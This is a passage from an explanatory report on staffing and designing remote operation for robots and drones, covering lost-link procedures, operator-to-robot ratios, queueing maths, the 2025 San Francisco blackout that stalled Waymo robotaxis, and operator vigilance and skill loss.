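The new operator's hand can then start 20 centimetres away from where the old operator's was without making the robot jump. This doesn't work for on/off settings, such as a fuel valve or a tool's power switch. For these, the new desk should show the current setting and block the transfer until its own switch matches. The stop command should work from both desks throughout the transfer, because a mismatch must not prevent an operator from stopping the robot.

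### Flying without a link

Before each flight, the crew loaded a lost-link route into the Predator B. The NTSB describes how it worked:

1. The aircraft turned to a preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds, unless it was already near or above a preset height.
2. It flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 kilometres) away at the preset height.
3. On arrival, or after 30 minutes, it began to fly a loop of preset points.
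4. It continued until a crew reconnected or the fuel ran out. It could not land by itself.

CBP's flight authorisation also required the aircraft to wait for 30 minutes at each of several places on the way back to its home airfield. This made its movements predictable, so controllers could keep other aircraft away. On the night of the crash, they expected it to follow a route it had flown in earlier lost-link events and closed the airspace below it down to the ground.

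The plan had several weaknesses. CBP had changed some routes without telling air traffic control. The preset height was still the 9,000 feet entered before take-off, although the aircraft was operating at about 15,000. A contractor had chosen the points on the route from satellite images on a website, some up to three years old, and nobody had used another method to check whether people lived below. The NTSB recommended routes that would reduce the danger to people on the ground, improve the chance of reconnecting and end in a safe place to crash.

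A ground robot that moves without its operator has to check its path as it goes, rather than copy the aircraft's preset route. At 15,000 feet in restricted airspace, a clear path will probably stay clear, but someone may leave a pram in a corridor a minute after the robot has passed.

Other parts of the practice carry over. An aircraft that loses its link climbs partly because height helps it regain radio contact, and a delivery robot could go back to the last place where it had a signal, if the way is clear. The robot should update its waiting place as it travels, since the spot chosen at the depot may be useless two miles away. Staff in a hospital or warehouse should also know where a robot will go if it loses its link, as controllers are supposed to know for aircraft.

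### Take-off, landing and changing crews

The US Air Force has flown Predator and Reaper aircraft over other continents from bases in the United States. The usual link runs through a satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. A picture takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the pilot through the satellite, and the pilot's command takes at least as long to reach the aircraft. With processing, the total delay is often more than a second.

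A 1.5-second delay is manageable at altitude, where an autopilot keeps the aircraft steady, but it is dangerous near a runway. At 100 knots, an aircraft travels 77 metres in that time, and a gust may need correcting sooner. The Air Force therefore stationed small crews at the airfields abroad to handle take-off and landing over a direct radio link.

Once the aircraft has climbed, the distant crew connects through the satellite. The two crews talk to each other, compare settings and agree on when to transfer control. The local crew keeps its link until the distant crew confirms that it has control. The crews reverse the process before landing. Crews also change during long flights, and the incoming pilot gets a briefing. At Nogales, pilots swapped every couple of hours, which also limits the boredom that researchers have found in drone crews.

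Automation is the other solution. The Air Force's Global Hawk and the US Army's Shadow were designed to land automatically. Some older drones, such as the Army's Hunter, relied on a pilot standing beside the runway. When the aircraft flew towards that pilot, its left was the pilot's right, which made steering mistakes easy. An operator who watches a robot through a camera on the opposite wall has the same problem, so the controls should match the operator's view or the picture should come from a camera on the robot.

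Ground robots can divide the work in a similar way: onboard software controls the moment of contact, and depot staff take over a delivery robot for loading. But in a home, the owner is the only person available to serve as the local crew.

### How often military aircraft crash

Craig Whitlock's 2014 *Washington Post* investigation, *When Drones Fall from the Sky*, reported the Air Force's rates for Class A accidents. At the time, these were accidents that caused a death or permanent total disability, destroyed an aircraft or did at least $2 million of damage.

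| Aircraft | Period | Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | First dozen years | 13.7 |
| Predator | From 2009 | 4.8 |
| Reaper | From 2009 | 3.2 |
| F-16, with a pilot on board | Previous five years | 2.0 |
| F-15, with a pilot on board | Previous five years | 1.5 |

The Predator's rate fell by about two thirds, which shows that remote operation can become much safer as the aircraft and crews improve. But the figures are more than a decade old, so they don't show the Reaper's current rate.

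The comparison also depends on whether accidents are counted per hour or per flight. CBP's Predator B, a close relative of the Reaper, typically flew for 14 hours at a time. At the Reaper's rate of 3.2 accidents per 100,000 hours, that is about one accident in 2,200 flights. If an F-16 flight lasts an hour and a half, the F-16 has about one accident in 33,000 flights. The Reaper's accident rate is therefore 1.6 times the F-16's per hour but 15 times the F-16's per flight. A robot company could similarly make its record look better by counting hours in which its robots mostly stand still. To judge the remote human, it should count accidents per takeover.

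Even a low hourly rate produces frequent accidents in a large fleet. At the Reaper's rate, the example fleet's 1,000 robots would have a serious accident every 31 hours.

Williams (2004) reviewed US military accidents for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and found that human factors played a part in 21 to 68 per cent of them, depending on the type of aircraft. For most types, mechanical or electrical failure was a more common cause. Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006) examined 221 US military accidents over 10 years and found human factors among operating crews in about 60 per cent. Human and technical causes can overlap, as in the Nogales accident, which began with a computer fault and ended with a skipped checklist. Williams also concluded that designers could have anticipated many of the accidents by analysing the controls and procedures. Robot companies can do this analysis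 before they have any accidents to study.

### One crew, several aircraft

In the 2000s, the Air Force tried to reduce the number of pilots it needed by using a control station from which one pilot could manage up to four Predators. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator. The arrangement suited aircraft in transit or watching a quiet area. But an aircraft that had to follow a moving vehicle or prepare to fire needed the pilot's full attention, so another pilot had to take the rest. The Air Force therefore had to keep spare pilots available, which reduced the saving, and it later stopped using the arrangement routinely.

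After the Nogales crash, the NTSB doubted that one pilot was enough even for one aircraft. It accepted that a single pilot might manage routine flights, but warned that an emergency could quickly overload that pilot. It recommended keeping a backup pilot, or someone equally able to help, readily available.

Some regulators now let one person oversee 50 delivery drones. The difference comes mainly from how much the aircraft can do without a pilot. If each of four Predators needs full attention 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least two will need it at once about 5 per cent of the time. With 50 drones that each need attention 0.1 per cent of the time, the overlap falls to about 0.1 per cent of the time.

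### What regulators allow for small drones

The approved numbers vary widely.

| Operator | Drones per pilot | Where or for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Wing, Australia | 50 | Deliveries from shopping centres |
| Wing, United States | 50 | Access-restricted area, May to August 2025 |
| Sunflower Labs, United States | 6 | Security patrols |
| Swoop Aero, Australia | 5 | Drone logistics, approved in 2022 |
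| Skydio, United States | 4 | Las Vegas police |

The Australian figure for Wing comes from Warwick's *Australia Leads Wing’s Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*, and the American one is in the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025). The American figure applied only where access was restricted to people taking part in the operation, so it is not evidence that one pilot can safely oversee 50 drones above ordinary streets.

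The waiver is still useful as a list of what the FAA required before it allowed the ratio. The drones had to follow preplanned routes inside a geofence, an electronic boundary, and have redundant flight-control and transmission systems. Each needed an independent way to end its flight safely if the main control system failed, and the crew had to check it before every flight. A failure in one drone had to leave the others unaffected. The control station had to warn the pilot if a drone lost its link or crossed the boundary.

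Wing says its drones plan their own routes, check their own condition and respond to problems, so individual flights need no human interaction. Its remote pilots oversee whole service areas. UPS Flight Forward told the FAA that it similarly planned to centralise its staff, with pilots in Kentucky flying deliveries in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio.

Zipline's drones can detect other aircraft up to 2 miles away with small microphones, and they also pick up position signals from nearby aircraft. FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* reports that the drones also have redundant flight-critical systems and go through more than 500 safety checks before a flight. On this basis, the FAA let Zipline fly without visual observers, people on the ground who watch the sky for other aircraft. The approval did not set a number of drones per pilot.

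The smaller ratios are also spreading. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026) reports that the New York Power Authority received an approval like the Las Vegas police's. Swoop Aero planned to go from five drones to 30, according to Australian Aviation.

Companies can make the ratio of drones to pilots sound larger by counting drones on the ground. Sunflower Labs (2026) says its six-drone approval can support at least 18 installed systems per pilot, because each drone can fly up to eight hours a day. The arithmetic is right if the company schedules the flights evenly. If 18 drones each flew their eight hours at random times, more than six would need to be in the air 39 per cent of the time. Patrols can be scheduled evenly because they can wait, but responses to burglar alarms can't be.

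A problem that affects many drones at once is even harder to handle. If a sudden storm hits 50 drones and the pilot spends 10 seconds on each, the last one waits more than eight minutes. The pilot therefore needs a single command that brings them all down, or the drones must be able to return or land on their own.

### Part 108

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would replace many of these individual approvals with general rules for flying drones beyond the operator's sight. The agency missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The next day the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July, so its terms could still change.

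The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs at companies that need a full operating certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* notes that companies would appoint flight coordinators only "as needed".

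The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would judge plans to fly several drones at once case by case. This is more sensible than a single limit because it accounts for how capable the drones are. It is also easier to exploit, since a company can justify more drones per coordinator by assuming a mild emergency. An auditor should ask which emergency the company assumed and how many drones it affected at once.

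The main dispute about the operator's role is over direct control. The FAA, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), observes that the industry increasingly relies on technology rather than human intervention for safety. Coordinators would therefore mostly give high-level commands through automated systems. Industry groups objected that this would effectively rule out flying by hand (DLA Piper, 2025). They have a point where a trained pilot could save a drone that its software can't. But few coordinators would get enough practice to do that well, and at Nogales an unpractised intervention after a screen froze led to a crash.

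The reporting rules would be valuable for ground robots too. Drone companies would have to report losses of control or communication, unplanned landings and the total flight hours of each drone. Regulators could then calculate failure rates, which they can't do for Tesla's remote driving.

### How the ground differs

Remotely piloted aircraft benefit from flying in space that other people mostly stay out of. The Predator B flew in a block of restricted airspace, and American delivery drones fly below 400 feet, which CANSO (2026) says keeps them separate from civil aviation. The proposed Part 108 would give drones priority over some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. AOPA, a private pilots' association, opposes this and wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft. A robot on the ground has to detect everyone, because people don't carry transponders.

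Height also gives an aircraft's operators time to respond. The Predator B stayed in the air for about 17 minutes after its engine stopped, whereas a falling humanoid reaches the floor in about a second.

Unlike an aircraft, a ground robot can usually stop and wait for an operator without following a route or burning fuel. A walking robot with a heavy load has less of this advantage than a wheeled one, and may need software more like an aircraft's.

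The tasks differ as well. If a drone can't deliver a parcel, it can bring the parcel back, and the customer is only disappointed. The drone's operator mostly has to approve a return or a landing. A robot that has taken half the dishes out of a dishwasher may have to make the same difficult movements to put them back, so its operator has to finish the job or leave a mess.

For this reason, a company can't apply a 50 to 1 ratio from delivery drones to generalist robots. That ratio would give the example fleet 20 operators. This is plenty if the robots report only real failures, which keep 5 operators busy on average, but the imperfect detector would require 29.

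## Setting the number of robots per operator

The number of robots one person can serve depends mainly on how long a robot can work alone and how long the person takes to help it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, put this into a formula for "fan-out", the number of robots a person can effectively operate at once:

$$FO=\frac{NT+IT}{IT}=\frac{NT}{IT}+1$$

$NT$ is neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. $IT$ is interaction time, which is how long the person needs to bring it back up. A driver can hardly neglect a car at all, so the fan-out for driving is about 1. In the example fleet, a robot needs help once every 10 hours on average, for 3 minutes:

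$$FO=\frac{600}{3}+1=201$$

By this formula, five operators could serve all 1,000 robots. But they would be busy all the time, and whenever several robots needed help at once, some would have to wait.

The formula can also give a worse design a higher fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This raises fan-out even though the robot does less work.

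Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that robots spend waiting, $WT$:

$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1$$

Robots wait because the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that they need help. If a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and each interaction takes 2 minutes, the original formula gives a fan-out of 11. An average wait of 2 minutes lowers it to 6.

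To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military aircraft. When an operator failed to notice a problem, the aircraft waited 264 seconds on average, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another aircraft. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 per cent in the most automated version, where the aircraft armed and fired unless the operator objected, and by up to 67 per cent in the others. Only three people tested each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but unnoticed problems clearly caused most of the waiting. Help requests avoid those waits, except when the robot's own detector misses the failure.

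### Experiments with one operator and many robots

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood ran races in which people used simulated robots to search mazes, with cash prizes for the fastest. They gave each person 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and measured the average number that were active.

| Robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
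| Bounces off and carries on | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a path around obstacles it can sense | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The same people could therefore run about one robot or about nine, depending on the robot, the maze and the screen. A company that measures its robot-to-operator ratio in tidy show homes will overestimate it for cluttered homes. These robots also never crashed, so operators could trust them more than they could trust real robots.

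Adding robots can also make results worse. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, gave 12 people two, four, six or eight simulated robots and eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze. Any robot still inside at the end counted as lost. The number of objects collected stopped rising at six robots, but people lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. They also became worse at choosing which robot to help next. The best team size was four to six.

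Neither fan-out formula predicted this reliably. With only two robots, operators had spare time and often stepped in before the robots needed help. This shortened the measured neglect time, so the original formula gave too low a fan-out. The version with waiting times gave more consistent estimates, but they were also too low. A pilot with two robots per operator is therefore poor evidence of how many robots an operator could handle.

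The largest number of robots per operator comes from a US military research programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two commanders who took turns directing a swarm of small drones and ground robots through a virtual-reality headset. The commanders completed their missions. Software estimated their workload from measurements such as speech and physical activity, and classed it as overload in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates.

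Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", which is fair for a swarm. The commander gave orders to groups, such as "survey this building", and the software chose the robots and planned their routes. This works because the robots share a mission. A hundred home robots with different problems in different kitchens would each need a separate answer.

### A shared pool as a queue

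Most fleets send each request to whichever operator is free, as a call centre does, instead of assigning particular robots to each operator. Queueing theory is therefore more useful than fan-out for setting the number of operators.

The starting point is the **offered load**, the average number of operators that the requests would keep busy. It is the number of requests per hour, $\lambda$, multiplied by the time each takes, $s$, in hours:

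$$a=\lambda s=100\times\frac{3}{60}=5$$

Five operators would not be enough, because requests don't arrive evenly. Time lost in a quiet spell is gone, so the queue from a busy spell would keep growing. The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges, gives the probability that a request has to wait when there are $c$ operators:

$$C=\frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}$$

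The mean wait over all requests, including those that don't wait, is

$$W=\frac{C\,s}{c-a}$$

| Operators | Requests that wait | Mean wait over all requests | Requests that wait more than a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 106 seconds | 42% |
| 7 | 32% | 29 seconds | 17% |
| 8 | 17% | 10 seconds | 6% |
| 9 | 8% | 4 seconds | 2% |
| 10 | 4% | 1 second | Under 1% |

Eight operators, with 125 robots each, look like a reasonable choice. The wait averages 10 seconds across all robots that need help, but the 17 per cent that have to queue wait a minute on average. About six robots an hour wait longer than a minute.

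The formula can underestimate waits because it makes several assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that any operator can take any request. If the company splits its eight operators into two teams of four, each trained for half of the requests, the mean wait rises from 10 seconds to 38. The formula also assumes that handling times vary only moderately. In the earlier example with 80 half-minute answers and 20 direct-control sessions of 13 minutes, the average handling time is still 3 minutes, but the long sessions tie up operators and the mean wait roughly doubles.

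Operators also need idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With a load of 5, eight operators are busy 63 per cent of the time, and seven would be busy just over 70 per cent. Keeping eight desks staffed day and night takes about 38 employees if each spends 35 hours a week at the desk.

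False alarms change the answer far more than any of this. The imperfect detector makes 585 requests an hour, a load of about 29. Keeping the share of requests that wait at about 16 per cent would take 36 operators, but they would be busy 81 per cent of the time. Keeping them busy less than 70 per cent of the time would take 42 operators, which means 24 robots per operator instead of 125.

### When many robots ask at once

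Erlang C also assumes that requests are independent, meaning one robot's trouble doesn't make another's more likely. A power cut, a faulty software update or a snowstorm breaks this assumption.

Suppose 300 robots in the example fleet ask for help at the same moment, while routine requests continue at 100 an hour. Each operator can handle 20 requests an hour, so eight can handle 160. Only 60 an hour are left for the backlog:

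$$T_{\text{clear}}=\frac{300}{8\times20-100}=5\text{ hours}$$

(If stuck robots cause no routine requests while they wait, it takes about four hours.)

If operators answer in order of arrival, the last of the 300 waits about 1 hour and 50 minutes. A robot that requests help with an unrelated problem a moment later waits about as long, because it joins the end of the queue. These afternoon waits occur with the same staffing that gave a mean wait of 10 seconds in the morning.

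### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's robotaxis had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission (2026), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a remote operator's confirmation before proceeding, and wait until someone answers.

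The table combines this account with the city's, from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Some traffic lights are dark, and Waymo sees no notable problems |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
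| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| After 17:14 | A stopped Waymo car blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car blocking a fire engine's route, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

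Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes on one page that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area during those hours, so each stopped nearly twice on average. The 1,593 stops also include those made for other reasons, such as heavy traffic, so the total doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an answer.

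In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the others, someone had to retrieve it, and SFCTA counts at least 63 of these manual retrievals. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). But the city's records show that first responders moved a driverless car at least four times.

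Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and attributes the delays to a spike in confirmation requests. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This explanation is convincing. Each request was sensible for a single car, but the blackout caused many cars to send one at once. Waiting cars then added to the traffic jams, which kept other cars in the affected area for longer.

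Waymo's phone line for emergency services, the backup route for reporting stuck cars, also failed. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on this line. San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the streets.

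There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same line, lasting 38 minutes in total. SFMTA says that Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

California's new 30-second limit for answering such calls should prevent long holds. The person who answers must also know the situation around the car, according to the California State Assembly, but a deputy fire chief told KQED that remote operators sometimes can't move the car.

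Waymo hasn't said how many requests its cars sent that evening, how many operators were on duty or how long the cars waited for answers. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how many more operators the company would have needed.

### Published ratios for robotaxis

Two months after the blackout, Waymo said that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The 70 include the specialists who deal with collisions and emergency services. Waymo must employ several times as many agents to cover every shift, although KQED describes 70 as the number it employs.

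Other companies count differently. Cruise told CNBC in November 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The New York Times had just reported 1.5 workers per Cruise car, but that figure covered the whole operations staff. The Chinese company Pony.ai said in August 2025 that it was on track to have one assistant for every 30 vehicles by the end of the year.

| Company | Vehicles per person | What the figure counts |
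|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | Agents on duty and the whole fleet, including parked cars |
| Cruise, November 2023 | 15–20 | Remote assistants and driverless cars |
| Cruise, November 2023 | 0.7 | All operations staff |
| Pony.ai, August 2025 | 30 | Remote assistants, as a target for the end of 2025 |

These figures don't show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. If a third of Waymo's fleet were charging or parked, each agent would cover about 29 working cars. Measuring rides per agent-hour avoids this problem. Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which gives about 34 rides per agent-hour.

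The number of robots per operator doesn't show how long robots wait for help. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. With 15 to 20 cars per assistant, each assistant would have been busy between 30 and 80 per cent of the time, so there could have been almost no queue or a long one. An auditor should ask for the number of requests in the busiest hour, the time each takes, and the share that wait longer than the robot can safely stay where it is.

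### Preparing for a surge

**Triage** puts the most urgent requests first. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the city that it had set up such a system. If 15 of the 300 stuck robots are blocking an exit or an ambulance, eight operators can deal with them in about six minutes. The other 285 still need the same work, so triage doesn't clear the backlog any sooner. Triage also depends on each robot reporting where it is and what it is blocking. A car that was harmless when it requested help may be blocking an ambulance ten minutes later, so its priority has to be updated while it waits.

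Reserve staff shorten the backlog. With 20 operators instead of eight, the example fleet clears it in an hour, or in about 1 hour and 48 minutes if the extra 12 need an hour to reach their desks. Clearing it in 10 minutes would require 95 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the corrected fan-out formula, wants the US government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. This is a reasonable demand, but given the numbers above, meeting it with staff alone would be expensive. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added.

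The same eight operators can clear the backlog in about two hours instead of five if the company pauses new work. The other 700 robots finish their current tasks and start no more, so routine requests soon stop. Waymo did this when it suspended its service, almost an hour after requests surged.

An automatic alert can make the decision faster. Waymo now has one for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The example fleet normally receives about 17 requests in 10 minutes and would reach 35 by chance only about three times a year, so 35 would be a good threshold. But in San Francisco, an alert based on requests would have come at around 5 p.m., after firefighters moved a Waymo car at 2:20. Reports from the power company or the emergency services could have given an earlier warning.

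**Fleet-wide answers** let one person settle the same question for many robots, much as the swarm commander gave orders to groups. Waymo can now mark a region as having a power outage, which gives its cars context they previously lacked and reduces their requests for help. If such an answer released 270 of the 300 robots, eight operators could clear the remaining 30 in half an hour.

If a shared answer is wrong, the mistake reaches every robot. If operators are wrong 2 per cent of the time, 300 separate answers will include about six mistakes. One answer shared by 300 robots will usually cause none, but it has a 2 per cent chance of causing 300. A second person should therefore check a shared answer, and a few robots should try it before the rest. It should apply only to a limited area and expire after a set time. Each robot must also keep checking its own surroundings, since a police officer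 may be directing traffic at one of the dark junctions.

**Fewer needless questions** reduce the operator's load on ordinary days as well as during surges. A company can find these questions in its logs by checking how often the operator's answer differed from what the robot would have done alone. The sample has to be large, because even if the answers never differed in 3,000 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. That rate is acceptable if a mistake means a misplaced sock, but not if it happens at a busy junction.

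Those logs mostly cover ordinary days, so engineers should also estimate how many requests would follow from each event that could affect many robots at once, such as a power cut, a mobile network outage, bad weather or a faulty software update. An evening power cut, for example, could leave hundreds of home robots unable to see. If each asked what to do, the operators would face the 300-robot backlog. Robots that can recognise a power cut could instead put down what they are holding, sit and wait until the lights come back on, and ask for help only if someone is in danger.

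## Keeping operators alert and in practice

How well an operator's performance holds up over a shift depends on the job, but a staffing plan assumes that the last answer is as good as the first. Some operators, like the supervisors who follow Serve Robotics' delivery robots on video, watch for trouble that seldom comes, and their main risk is missing it. Others, like Waymo's and Tesla's, answer requests. They know when to look, so their main risk is agreeing without looking properly. Operators in either job can lose the skills they need for a rare, difficult case.

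### Watching for trouble that seldom comes

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory test, people watched a clock hand for two hours. The hand moved in regular steps but occasionally made a double jump, which they had to report. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and did only slightly worse after that.

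This fall in the detection of rare events is called the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that most later studies found the same steep early drop, although individuals rarely follow the group's curve. Detection can also fall much sooner, within three minutes, in a test that *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) recommends. Viewers see a series of images for 0.8 seconds each and must spot the one in ten that stays for 1.12 seconds.

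Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that people may detect less because they can no longer tell real events from harmless ones, or because they have become more reluctant to respond. The standard measure of how well someone tells them apart is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of real events the person reports, $F$ is the share of harmless ones they report by mistake, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a watcher's $H$ falls from 85 to 75 per cent, and $F$ was 5 per cent at the start. If $F$ has fallen to 2.2 per cent, $d'$ is unchanged and the watcher has only become more cautious. If $F$ has risen to 10 per cent, the watcher really is worse at telling them apart. A company can treat the first problem by no longer penalising false alarms. The second calls for rest or a clearer picture.

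Researchers also disagree about why vigilance falls. Overload theories hold that constant watching uses up a limited mental resource, and several studies have found that vigilance falls more when the task is harder. Underload theories hold that monotony lets the mind wander, which fits studies in which people did better when the task was more varied or they had a second task. Both could be right at different levels of demand. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which performance fell under low and high load but not in between, though a later study did not find the same pattern.

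One critic, Hancock, argues that the decrement is largely a product of laboratories, which force people to watch something they don't care about. One study offers some support, as people checking mammograms showed no fall in sensitivity over time. But *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* reports that researchers have found the decrement in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security camera monitoring and baggage screening. The closest evidence for remote vehicle supervisors comes from drivers of automated cars, who also detect fewer critical events over time. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* adds that drivers in this state are likely to turn to other activities, as the safety driver of an Uber test car did before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

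In *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on process control, Bainbridge (1983) concludes that even a highly motivated person can't watch a nearly eventless display effectively for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge therefore assigns the monitoring to an automatic audible alarm, which is roughly what a robot's help request is. This leaves open who would notice if the alarm failed.

### Four hours with little to do

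Waiting for requests can be as dull as watching. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated military vehicles for four hours, with software that needed their input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart's (2010) thesis on the same experiment, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles*, reports that thirty people took part, three to a room, each with four vehicles of their own. They had snacks, magazines and internet access, and cameras recorded them.

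The required work took up only 1.9 per cent of their time, but they spent 11.4 per cent of it working, a share that hardly differed between the three groups. They made extra work for themselves, for example by ordering more searches and asking for new plans. People who did more of this found and destroyed targets more successfully but also hindered the software's tracking. Bored robot operators could similarly disturb robots that are working well. Tesla's rule that operators connect only to cars the software assigns them is a sensible protection against this.

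Participants were distracted for almost half the time, and their focus declined from hour to hour. More focused participants generally performed better. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, and the second-best performer, who scored 1 per cent below the top scorer, kept switching between the screen and other things.

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to produce this switching with chimes that came more and then less often in a cycle. Nine students each did two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. The chimes made no significant difference to their scores, and some students found them confusing because they were already paying attention. The group was distracted only 12 per cent of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about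 people whose attention wanders. The most distracted student scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them, but one person's result is weak evidence.

The example fleet's eight operators are busy 63 per cent of the time, so they have little chance to get this bored. But if the fleet became more reliable and its failures fell by 90 per cent, two operators could handle the remaining 10 requests an hour. Each would be busy only a quarter of the time, which is closer to the conditions of this experiment.

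### Saying yes a thousand times

Operators who receive plenty of requests can become complacent, because the robot's suggestion is nearly always right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this with a simulated cockpit in which software monitored the engines while people did other tasks. People caught about a third of the failures the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the engines to monitor caught nearly all of them.

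Even without automation, people miss more targets when targets are rare, because they stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did.

Remote assistance combines both conditions. According to Motional's letter to Senator Markey, its agents mainly approve the car's plans or suggest paths, and the company measures how many requests they complete and how quickly. An agent who approves everything immediately would do well on both measures. Waymo also measures correctness, but even that may not reveal the habit. If 1 plan in 1,000 is wrong, an agent who approves every plan without looking is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A random audit of 200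 answers has an 82 per cent chance of containing no wrong plans, so this agent would usually get a perfect score.

This doesn't explain every wrong answer. The Austin operator's "No" was a misjudgement but not necessarily a habit.

### Losing the skill for the hardest cases

Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people the tasks that designers could not automate and takes away the easier work that kept them in practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has been monitoring a machine may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators also take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

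Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Robotaxi companies similarly rely on earlier driving experience. Tesla prefers candidates with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience, and Aurora has retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers. Few people have comparable experience for operating humanoids.

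The best measurements of skill loss come from pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and scored what the pilots did.

| Skill | Result |
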